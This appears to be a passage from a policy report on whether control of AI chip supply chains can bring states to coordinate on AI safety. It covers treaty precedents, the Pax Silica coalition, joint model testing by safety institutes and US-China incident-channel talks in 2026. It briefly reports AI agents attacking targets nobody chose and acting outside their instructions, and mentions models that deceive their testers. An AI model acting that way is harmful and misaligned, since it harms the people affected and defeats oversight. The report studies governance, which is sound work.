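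The Montreal Protocol discourages countries from staying out mainly through Article 4, which bans trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products containing them. A non-member could still make CFCs, but it could not sell them, or refrigerators containing them, to any member. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven states, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so non-members were shut out of a large market from the start, and that market grew with every new member. Nordhaus's proposed climate clubs would use a similar penalty.

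Barrett points out that the threat to cut off trade was credible because carrying it out would have protected the members. If they cut production and outsiders did not, factories and sales would move abroad unless the members banned trade with those outsiders. According to Barrett, the members never had to carry out the threat. A supplier that withholds AI chips, by contrast, loses sales.

Developing countries also got money and more time. From 1990 rich members paid their compliance costs through a Multilateral Fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. India had planned to expand its CFC production and at first stayed out. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that it joined in 1992, when it faced a shrinking export market and could expect payments if it signed. Because both incentives were present at once, India's decision does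 not show whether the shrinking market or the money mattered more.

Substitutes made all of this much easier. The companies that made CFCs were best placed to develop the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. DuPont publicly backed international limits in 1986, a year before the treaty. The costs were modest, and ozone loss threatened every country with more skin cancer. Barrett calls these starting conditions "unusually favourable", although he thinks the treaty's design also made a huge difference.

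The Montreal Protocol's adjustment clause lets members tighten the limits on a listed chemical as the science changes. This takes a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed members. The change binds every member, usually after six months. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. By 1998 the members had adjusted or amended the protocol seven times. An AI treaty could likewise require ratification only for new kinds of limits, such as limits on research into algorithms.

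Barrett contrasts this with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. In 2005 Canada's emissions were 30% above its Kyoto target. The penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period, but the offending country could demand a generous target for that period before agreeing to it. He recommends splitting the climate problem into separate agreements, each with enforcement that suits it. For AI, that would mean separate agreements on testing and on pacing.

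### How AI chips compare

The four goods differ in ways that affect both how long a hold lasts and what it can achieve:

| | Uranium and reactors | CoCom goods | CFCs | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Very high for ore in 1945; a few reactor suppliers later | High, but spread over many companies and products | A few large companies, but easy to make | Very high at several stages |
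| Substitutes | Ore in territory the Soviet Union controlled | Copied, stolen or smuggled goods | Replacements that did the same job | Huawei's chips; rented or smuggled chips |
| Ease of detection | Good at declared plants; secret ones are harder | Poor | Good in the atmosphere; poor at the border | Good for large sites; poor for small ones and for what chips are doing |
| Ownership | Mostly governments | Private companies that lost sales | Private companies that could sell the replacements | Private companies that lose sales |

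Chips most resemble uranium in 1945 in how concentrated the supply is, and CoCom goods in who owns them and how easily they leak. They have little in common with CFCs, because a hidden training run doesn't leave a trace in the air the way CFC emissions do. In 2018 scientists noticed that one CFC was declining in the atmosphere more slowly than expected, and within a year they had traced much of the excess to eastern China.

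Substitutes for CFCs made it easier to obey the Montreal Protocol, whereas Huawei's substitute chips make it easier to refuse a deal. A pacing agreement has no equivalent of a CFC replacement, because a country that slows its AI development gives something up. Shared safety tests require countries to give up much less, so a trade measure like the Protocol's seems better suited to them than to pacing.

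### Denial without an offer

Groves's purchases and CoCom kept goods from the Soviet Union without offering it anything for accepting common rules. Both probably delayed Soviet progress by some years, but neither led to such rules. The NPT and the Montreal Protocol offered access in return for joining, and nearly every state joined. This fits the argument that a supplier has to be willing to sell to a rival that signs. The Baruch Plan also shows that an offer is not enough if the rival doubts it will receive what it was promised.

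But both cases of pure denial were aimed at a rival superpower, and the one generous offer to that rival also failed. The offers that worked were mostly made to weaker countries. The target may therefore explain the results more than the offer does. The Soviet Union did join both successful treaties, but it helped negotiate them and had its own reasons to want them. Its participation is a better precedent for writing rules with China than for presenting China with terms.

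Three cases are too few to settle this, and they aren't a random sample, since people remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, only two major arms control agreements outside the nuclear field have had verification requirements since the Second World War, and states have abandoned one. The other, the Chemical Weapons Convention, also restricts trade with non-members, and the 1994 trade agreement on intellectual property tied common rules to market access. Adding these two agreements might strengthen the case for conditional access, but neither required a great power to slow down on a technology it thought would decide its future.

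## Whether the countries that hold the supply chain coordinate on safety research

Sharing safety research is the easiest form of coordination, and the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines are mostly friendly with one another. If control of the supply chain helps states work together on safety, these countries should be sharing safety research long before they reach a pacing agreement. Pax Silica is the obvious place to look for such sharing, because it has brought most of these countries together.

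### How Pax Silica grew

Jacob Helberg of the State Department launched the Pax Silica coalition in Washington on 12 December 2025. Seven countries signed its founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven founders, but eleven seems to be the membership in April 2026, when the article appeared.

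Washington chose partners for what they could add to the supply chain. The Atlantic Council lists chipmaking in Japan and South Korea, minerals in Australia, and energy and state investment funds in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Among other important suppliers, Taiwan took part without signing, and the Netherlands, which alone can block the sale of EUV machines, stayed out for the first six months despite Washington's repeated requests to join.

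Access to American AI technology gave India a strong reason to join Pax Silica. The Biden administration's framework of January 2025 would have let India buy advanced chips only under licence. Pax Silica offers trusted partners the full range of American AI technology, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls a reversal. A supplier could attach a safety condition to such an offer, but the declaration India signed in February 2026 contains none.

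The coalition grew fastest around its second summit, on 25 June 2026. Ten members joined that week, including the Netherlands, Germany, the European Union, Kazakhstan and Panama, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories of the founding declaration. A looser group of 35 governments had signed the June statement on AI opportunity. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the coalition non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

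Pax Silica's money is meant for mines, factories and ports. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", costing up to $50 million, to check cargo passing through Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million had been spent or whether the Panama contract had been awarded.

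The Panama project could still help with safety by accident. It would use cryptography to confirm what a shipment contains, and location checks cannot follow chips in transit. Governments that built such a system to speed up trade could later use its records to trace chips under a pacing agreement.

### Model safety in the coalition's declarations

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints the December declaration in full. The signatories agree to work together on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models". They want to reduce "coercive dependencies" and coordinate how they enforce their rules on sensitive technology. The declaration's closest reference to model safety is its description of "trustworthy systems" as essential to the signatories' security and prosperity.

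The signatories don't define "trustworthy", but elsewhere in the declaration a trusted network is one that no country of concern controls. Trust in this sense depends on who built a system, not on how it behaves. A model from a reliable American company could still deceive its users or help someone make a biological weapon. The declaration doesn't use the word "safety", and no signatory has promised to test models for either risk.

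In June the coalition moved further from safety rules. Helberg said of the new statement that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. He also had to address the dangers of AI, because the summit took place while Washington was still blocking foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He said the administration saw danger "in a practical way", as threats to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. Those threats cover one of the four dangers Amodei wants developers to test their models for. They don't include loss of control, the subject of much safety research.

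The third text is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. Ten governments, the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE, signed it at a retreat that Helberg had called. They plan a joint list of critical technologies that need more protection, according to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration*. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, but on 24 November *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, still reported ten signatories.

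The ten governments proposed five working groups, according to Bureaucracy Times, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. None is about model testing or safety research. The declaration creates no treaty obligations, and each government will decide later what to do about it, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

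The group on technology security could still improve safety by helping to prevent the theft of model weights, since whoever steals them can remove the model's safeguards. But the signatories define sensitive technology to include knowledge, software and components whose transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. An official could read that definition to cover a method for testing models. The group might then make it harder for members' scientists to discuss safety with Chinese colleagues.

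### China's organisation and the letter about choosing sides

China has a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Russia and Belarus are among its founders, according to SB News' *Development under control*. Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that twenty-nine countries signed its founding treaty on 16 July 2026. The treaty gives WAICO a stronger legal form than Pax Silica, which is based on declarations.

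WAICO's supporters say it will work on safety. Vladimir Norov, who heads the Central Asian Artificial Intelligence Association, said its purpose was to turn political declarations into practical cooperation on standards, safety and training. In a friendly interview two weeks after the signing, he hoped members would recognise one another's risk assessments, according to Xinhua's *Создание Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области искусственного интеллекта является исторической вехой* (2026). If they did, a country without its own testers could rely on a Chinese test, much as small countries rely on large ones to approve medicines. Much of WAICO's appeal to poorer members probably comes from training places and Chinese technology, such as a weather warning system, rather than from safety work.

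Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both bodies, and it did so within weeks. That alarmed Washington, partly because Kazakhstan has minerals that chipmakers need. By mid-August the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 governments that signed the June statement. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a line from the draft, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." In the draft, the department describes signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment and urges governments to choose deliberately, without naming China.

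It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter. Reuters, which revealed the draft, could not find out when it would be sent or whether the wording would change first, and the State Department refused to discuss "purportedly leaked internal documents". No government is known to have left either body because of the letter. In November, Free Press Journal still named Kazakhstan among the countries that had joined Pax Silica, although it was not one of the ten that signed in San Francisco. The American think tank CSIS found in a September report that many middle powers were joining everything instead of choosing sides, according to Science and Technology Daily, an official Chinese newspaper with an interest in that finding.

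Washington has a reasonable argument for making countries choose between the two bodies when the subject is export controls, because a member that helps draw up a joint list of sensitive technologies could pass it on to Beijing. The argument is much weaker for safety research. A country in both bodies could carry test methods and incident reports between them, and neither side would lose much if the other learned to run better tests. Forcing countries to choose would remove these go-betweens, which are useful because American and Chinese officials don't trust each other.

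### The bodies that do share safety research

Some governments began testing AI models together before Pax Silica existed. In November 2024 the Biden administration hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had also dropped "safety" from its name that June, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

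The network's members have run tests together. In the first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 to see whether they would get the same results. Small differences in method can change a score substantially, so a government that wants to rely on another's test has to know how the other ran it.

Singapore led the second exercise, in early 2025. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, including French, Telugu and Kiswahili, and used them to test whether two open-weight models would refuse harmful requests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports two problems that tests in English alone would have missed. The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and a comparison with human reviewers showed that the AI models grading the answers were not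 equally reliable in every language.

The third exercise, in mid-2025, dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The aim was mainly to learn how to test agents, because an agent can fail a task for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a broken tool.

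The nine participants listed in the papers on the second and third exercises are all the founding members except the United States, which has the most control over the supply chain. It has kept testing AI systems, though. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described how the American and British institutes had looked for flaws in their systems. The American institute has also published tests of DeepSeek's models, which the Commerce Department used to warn people against Chinese AI. The United States shares safety work with Britain and sometimes uses it to compete with China, but it has put less effort into the wider network.

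The exercises also show that joint testing depends little on chips. Both models in the second exercise were open-weight, so every institute could run its own copy without needing a government's permission. The strongest American models are closed, so a foreign institute can test them only if the developer agrees and the American government does not object. Britain's institute has access because American companies grant it voluntarily. In *Allies and partners*, Scott and Pan (2026) call the network "an excellent starting point" and want the United States and Britain to share their test results with other countries. Control of the supply chain could help a great deal here, since the American government could guarantee its partners the access they now have to request.

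Governments have also pooled money for research. Britain's institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million to fund work on keeping advanced AI under human control. Canada's safety institute is a partner and helps fund the research, though Canada is outside Pax Silica. Amazon, an American company, offered computing power through its cloud business without any decision by the coalition.

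China is not a member of the network, but it takes part in Bengio's International AI Safety Report. The countries at Britain's 2023 summit commissioned the report as a shared account of what scientists know about the risks. Bengio's team published the first edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 experts contributing. About 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers. According to *Time*, the United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

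The report summarises published research, so a government that contributes to it reveals no secrets. This helps explain how it can include China, but it also limits what the report can do. The report can note that tests of dangerous abilities are unreliable, while the network's members can work together to improve one.

### What rivals can share without helping each other compete

The choice of which safety research to share matters much more between rivals than between allies, because the same finding can make a model both safer and more capable. For example, developers began training models on human feedback partly to make them behave as people wanted, but the technique also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A country that had shared it with a rival would have helped the rival's industry.

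Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine three ways joint safety research could backfire. It could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in software that both sides will use. They conclude that shared protocols and ways to verify what a developer is doing may be suitable areas for cooperation between rivals.

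Verification is a suitable subject for rivals to research together because they learn little from it about building better models. For example, a device that shows whether a group of chips is training a model or answering questions does not speed up training. Both sides are also more likely to trust a device they designed together. The main danger is that a partner learns how to fool the device. Both sides can reduce this risk by publishing the design and inviting people to break it, so that the device's reliability does not depend on secrecy.

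Protocols are agreed procedures, such as what to put in an incident report or when to stop a test that is going wrong. They contain almost no technical secrets. Competing airlines and aircraft manufacturers similarly share accident findings because a crash harms them all.

The same three questions help to sort other kinds of safety research:

| Research | What a rival could gain | What it is fairly safe to share |
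|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | The questions, which it could use to train a model or to see which skills matter | Test methods and error rates |
| Ways to make models follow instructions | More useful products | Examples of failures, such as models that deceive their testers |
| Studies of how models work inside | Ideas for more efficient designs | Tools that work on older, public models |
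| Protection of model weights | Knowledge of weak points | General security standards |

Some of these judgements depend on how far apart the two sides are. If both already know a technique, sharing it gives up no advantage. Chinese developers are close behind, so they probably already know many American alignment methods. An American official may still refuse to share a method whose value is unclear, because critics will notice a leak more readily than an accident that sharing prevented.

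Sharing safety research can benefit the United States even if China gives nothing back, because an accident with a Chinese model could harm Americans. In the early 1960s, American officials spoke openly about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would install something similar. They did so while the CoCom embargo on the Soviet bloc was in force. A government can therefore withhold chips from a rival and still share safety measures, provided it defines sensitive knowledge narrowly.

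### The Paris Call

Six days before the San Francisco Declaration, a different group made promises specifically about model safety. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to alert one another to serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

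The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Canada is outside Pax Silica, and France belongs only through the European Union. So some of the governments most willing to make safety promises were among those with the weakest ties to the supply coalition.

The American companies' signatures may matter more than the governments'. OpenAI and Anthropic can let outsiders test their models and can report incidents without waiting for the US government to join any agreement. But the words "where appropriate" let each company decide when a test should happen. A company also cannot guarantee access, because its government may withdraw it, as the suspension in June showed, so a promise from the US government would be worth more to a foreign tester than one from a developer.

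Both November texts are voluntary, so neither is a stronger form of coordination. The San Francisco signatories agreed to protect AI technology from outsiders, and the Paris signatories agreed to check whether it is safe. Britain, Japan and South Korea could do both, since neither text forbids what the other calls for.

### Whether membership predicts cooperation

One simple test is to count how many members of the supply coalition also helped to found the network of institutes:

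| Group | Members | Also founders of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica at its launch, December 2025 | 7 | 6 |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | 6 |
| Pax Silica, August 2026 | 25 | 7, or at least 12 counting EU countries that the European Commission represents |

At the launch, Israel was the only member of the coalition outside the network. Even in August, more than a quarter of Pax Silica's members were founders of the network, compared with about 2% of other countries (Canada, France and Kenya). So membership does predict cooperation on safety, in that a Pax Silica member is more likely than most countries to test models with others.

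The coalition cannot have caused this overlap, because the network is 13 months older. More likely, rich countries with close ties to the United States and their own AI industries tend to join both. The overlap also shrank as the coalition grew, because a coalition that picks members for what they supply will include many with no testers to contribute. The United States brought in Qatar for its capital, Kazakhstan for its minerals and Panama for its canal, and none of them had a safety institute in the network.

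The share of the supply chain a country controls predicts its role in joint safety research even less well than membership does. The United States controls the most but has become less active in the shared bodies since 2025. Britain makes few advanced chips but leads much of the joint work. Singapore, which led all or part of two of the three exercises, is mainly a trading and data-centre hub. The British and Singaporean governments both decided to pay for a capable institute.

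The coalition is only a year old, and officials who get to know one another through regular meetings on chips could still add safety to the agenda. The Atlantic Council suggests that Pax Silica could become a common regulatory zone for AI, with standards as strong as its supply arrangements. Members that want access to American technology would have a good reason to accept those standards. Washington has enough control to make safety research a condition of membership, but the Trump administration has instead used the coalition to gather support for lighter regulation.

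An early sign of change would be if the working group on technology security gave partner institutes a guaranteed right to test American frontier models before release, with rules to protect the weights. The United States would give up little, since its companies already grant such access to Britain, and the other members would gain a safety benefit they cannot get from the network alone.

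## Military standards and the US-China talks of 2026

The United States has not made safety rules a condition of chip sales, even to its partners. Getting China to accept such rules is harder, and military AI may be the hardest subject to raise, because armies keep their systems secret and each side fears that the other will gain an advantage. Yet after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met for the third time in 2026, the American side reported an agreement on how armed forces should use AI. If China agreed in order to get chips, or to avoid losing them, this would be the best evidence so far for supporters of supply chain controls.

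### The three meetings and the chip decisions around them

| When and where | Chips | AI and military affairs |
|---|---|---|
| January, Washington | BIS starts to review H200 sales to China case by case | |
| May, Beijing | The leaders do not discuss export controls | They discuss AI safety and sign nothing |
| 20 September, New York | The United States keeps chip controls out of the talks | It proposes that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents |
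| 23–25 September, Washington | China's list of results has nothing on chips | Both governments announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel, and their militaries plan a memorandum on crises |
| 16 November, Washington | The Commerce Department releases the remote access rule | |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | The rule takes effect | Xi calls for human control of AI, and a day later Bessent reports a pledge on military decisions |

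The Beijing summit was mostly about trade. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year of farm goods and Chinese promises on rare earths, but does not mention AI. In June, People's Daily Online's *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* (2026) reported that the two leaders had also agreed to launch an AI dialogue between their governments. Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed shared safety standards without reaching an agreement, and that the US trade representative said chip controls never came up. The Heritage Foundation (2026) found no new export controls or tariffs among the results.

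Stan also reports that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in all. By July, a US trade official said that very few had shipped, and in September Chinese customs officers were still blocking them.

In September, a few days before Xi arrived, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident alerts to Vice Premier He Lifeng. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). But *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests for the visit. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning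 the Justice Department. Within two days, both governments had announced the dialogue and the channel.

The chip rule came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" the next day (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). But Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had done for no other foreign leader, and they talked for an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

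### What each government says they agreed

The two governments' September announcements are very similar. Both list a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents, though the White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November and China said "in" November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, prints the two texts together. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" throughout. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

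Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, which nobody has built. The difference is probably only one of vocabulary, but an official who has to decide whether a misbehaving customer-service model is a "super intelligence incident" will need a better definition.

The November accounts differ much more. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement with Trump. The article does not mention military decisions or chips.

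The military pledge comes from an interview that Bessent gave to CNBC the next day, and he described it in three ways, which AsiaOne quotes:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These would be three different rules. The first would apply every time a drone's software picked a target. The second would leave minor actions to machines, and nobody has said what makes an action major. The third would cover only the start of an operation, so a general could order an attack and let autonomous weapons choose every target in it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

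BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on AI safety. It did not say what the guardrails were, and the phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in Xinhua's account or Bessent's interview. It is safer to treat the phrase as a loose description of the talks than as the name of an agreement.

The pledge Bessent described may be real despite China's silence. In May the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons. Chinese statements affirmed neither claim, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). By September, the claim about Iran had become an agreed position. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)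 includes a line that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, but does not mention North Korea. If the military pledge is real, China may publish its own version after the leaders' next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### How the incident channel might work

The American proposal covered AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He gave no start date for the alert channel and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but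 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later nobody had said publicly who would staff it.

The closest precedent is an agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971. Each promised to notify the other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They had already set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Both steps came during the CoCom embargo, and the United States offered no technology in return. The two governments acted because they feared that one of them would mistake an accident for an attack.

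AI creates a similar danger. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that major powers that already distrust each other deeply could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital network without instructions from anyone, Chinese analysts might trace the attack to American servers and suspect the National Security Agency. A quick call from Washington naming the company and giving the server addresses could prevent retaliation.

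But a government can only report what it knows. Soldiers guard nuclear weapons and report accidents to their own commanders, whereas a private developer may be the first to notice that its agents are acting outside their instructions, and may prefer to say nothing. The channel therefore depends on domestic laws that make companies report incidents quickly. A state that attacked on purpose could also use the channel to claim the attack was an accident. Sending logs with the alert would make that lie harder to sustain, though the logs might also reveal how the company's systems work.

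A crisis channel between the United States and China works only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Regular tests of the channel would build that habit, even if the first messages were about minor incidents.

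### Whether chips brought China to agree

What China accepted in 2026 has three plausible explanations. China may have responded to American control of chips, shared Washington's fear of AI accidents, or given the Trump administration some easy results to help the trade talks.

The evidence for chip leverage is weak. By the American side's account, chip controls never came up in May and were excluded in September. When Washington changed the controls in November, it tightened them and asked for nothing that would have reversed the decision. China therefore faced the same chip policy whether or not it agreed to the incident channel. In the earlier bargaining example, a rival in that position refuses any deal that requires it to give something up. China accepted this one within a week, which suggests it gave up almost nothing.

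The timing also counts against the November rule having produced the military pledge, because both governments had already expressed most of the idea behind it before Washington applied any new pressure. Xi had said at the White House in September that AI must stay under human control. On 10 November, six days before the rule came out, Bessent said he expected to discuss keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

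A better argument for control is that leverage can work without anyone mentioning it. Xi wanted looser controls, and he may have thought that cooperating on AI incidents would make Trump more willing to grant them. In *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (May 2026), CSIS judged that Beijing was trying to prevent new tariffs and export controls. If that was Xi's plan, it failed, because the next change in the controls went against him. A government that wants to use its leverage to get further agreements would normally reward the first one.

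China accepted the incident channel but not the chip policy, and its officials continued to object to American control. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness between the two countries meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Xi told Trump that they should draw on each other's strengths in AI and "not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

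Shared fear explains the subject of the agreements much better than chip controls do. Between May and September, Washington barely changed its chip controls, but AI agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had chosen. The American side reportedly came to the September talks planning to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents. It then proposed alerts about incidents, which fits a concern about accidents. The day before the summit, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared rules, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also asked for a global alert system.

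Fear does less to explain why the two governments have done so little since. Officials who expected a dangerous incident soon would hurry to appoint someone to answer the phone. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The channel's negotiators may have been more worried than the president.

The third explanation, trade, accounts for the timing. The truce in the trade war was due to end on 10 November, and the two sides extended it to 10 January at the September summit. In China's list of eight results, the AI dialogue and channel come seventh. Leaders who want a summit to look successful tend to choose items that are easy to grant, and an unstaffed alert channel is relatively easy. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, told Ng that both sides might start with something relatively easy, such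 as farm trade, to show results and build trust.

Trade has overridden security before. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the administration paused plans to punish China for the Salt Typhoon hacks, which may have exposed nearly every American's phone data, because officials feared damaging the trade deal. If trade is the main reason for the AI results, they should weaken when the trade relationship does. The January deadline may test this. If the truce collapses and the channel survives, fear of accidents probably matters more than trade.

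Trade probably brought the two governments to the table, and fear of AI probably put it on the agenda. Chips explain little of what happened. Chip leverage could still work, because Washington never tried the conditional offer that Salib and Goldstein propose. The talks of 2026 show that China will accept AI measures that require little sacrifice without getting chips in return, but a pacing agreement would require it to give up far more.

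These events also weaken the critics' argument that tighter controls drive China away. Xi had a good excuse in November to cancel the meeting or drop AI from it, and he did neither. In August 2022, two months before the broad chip controls, China broke off several military talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. It agreed to restore them in November 2023, a month after Washington had tightened those controls. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2024) records that the two countries also agreed then to limited cooperation on AI. Whether their militaries talk seems to depend much more on Taiwan than on chips.

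### Earlier standards for military AI

The pledge that Bessent described has several predecessors, and none of them is binding:

| Standard | What it asks of states | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US political declaration on military AI (2023) | Obey international law, test systems, train operators and be able to shut systems down | 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but not China or Russia |
| REAIM summits (from 2023) | General principles on responsible military use | 35 of 85 states at the February 2026 summit endorsed its text; the United States and China did not |
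| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | Keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments published it, with no means of checking it |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons (since 2014) | Eleven guiding principles, agreed in 2019 | No treaty |

The most useful comparison is the 2024 statement, in which Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons (cited in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). Biden's administration considered its chip controls non-negotiable and tightened them again about two weeks later. So China had already made one promise on military AI with no prospect of getting chips in return.

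The Lima statement was also an easy promise to make, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission. Each side would probably keep humans in control even if the other did not. The 2026 pledge is more ambitious because it also covers conventional weapons, where letting machines decide can bring a real advantage, but there is less evidence that both leaders made it.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands holds the chokepoint in chipmaking machines and South Korea the one in memory, but neither made its exports conditional on endorsing the summit texts. China endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in February 2023, when the Dutch government was already preparing to restrict exports of its chipmaking machines. China declined to endorse the second text, in Seoul in 2024,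 which about 60 states supported, including the United States. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, neither China nor the United States endorsed the text.

The Chinese and US governments probably withdrew because they became less willing to accept even loose limits as military AI became more useful. The chip controls are a less likely explanation for China's withdrawal, since the United States later withdrew too and no one was withholding chips from it. Both governments now seem to prefer short statements to each other over texts that dozens of other states help to write.

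The UN talks take place under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Guterres called for a binding ban by 2026, but the talks have not produced one. Definitions are a large part of the problem. China has proposed banning only weapons that are lethal, act without human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and teach themselves new abilities. A weapon that meets the first four conditions but cannot learn would not be covered. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target.

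Both armies could build drones that choose their own targets and still claim to respect a pledge that humans must be involved, because a person will have designed the drone, decided where to send it and launched it. For the pledge to restrain either army, the two governments would have to specify at which of these points a human must be able to refuse.

### Whether suppliers could enforce a military standard

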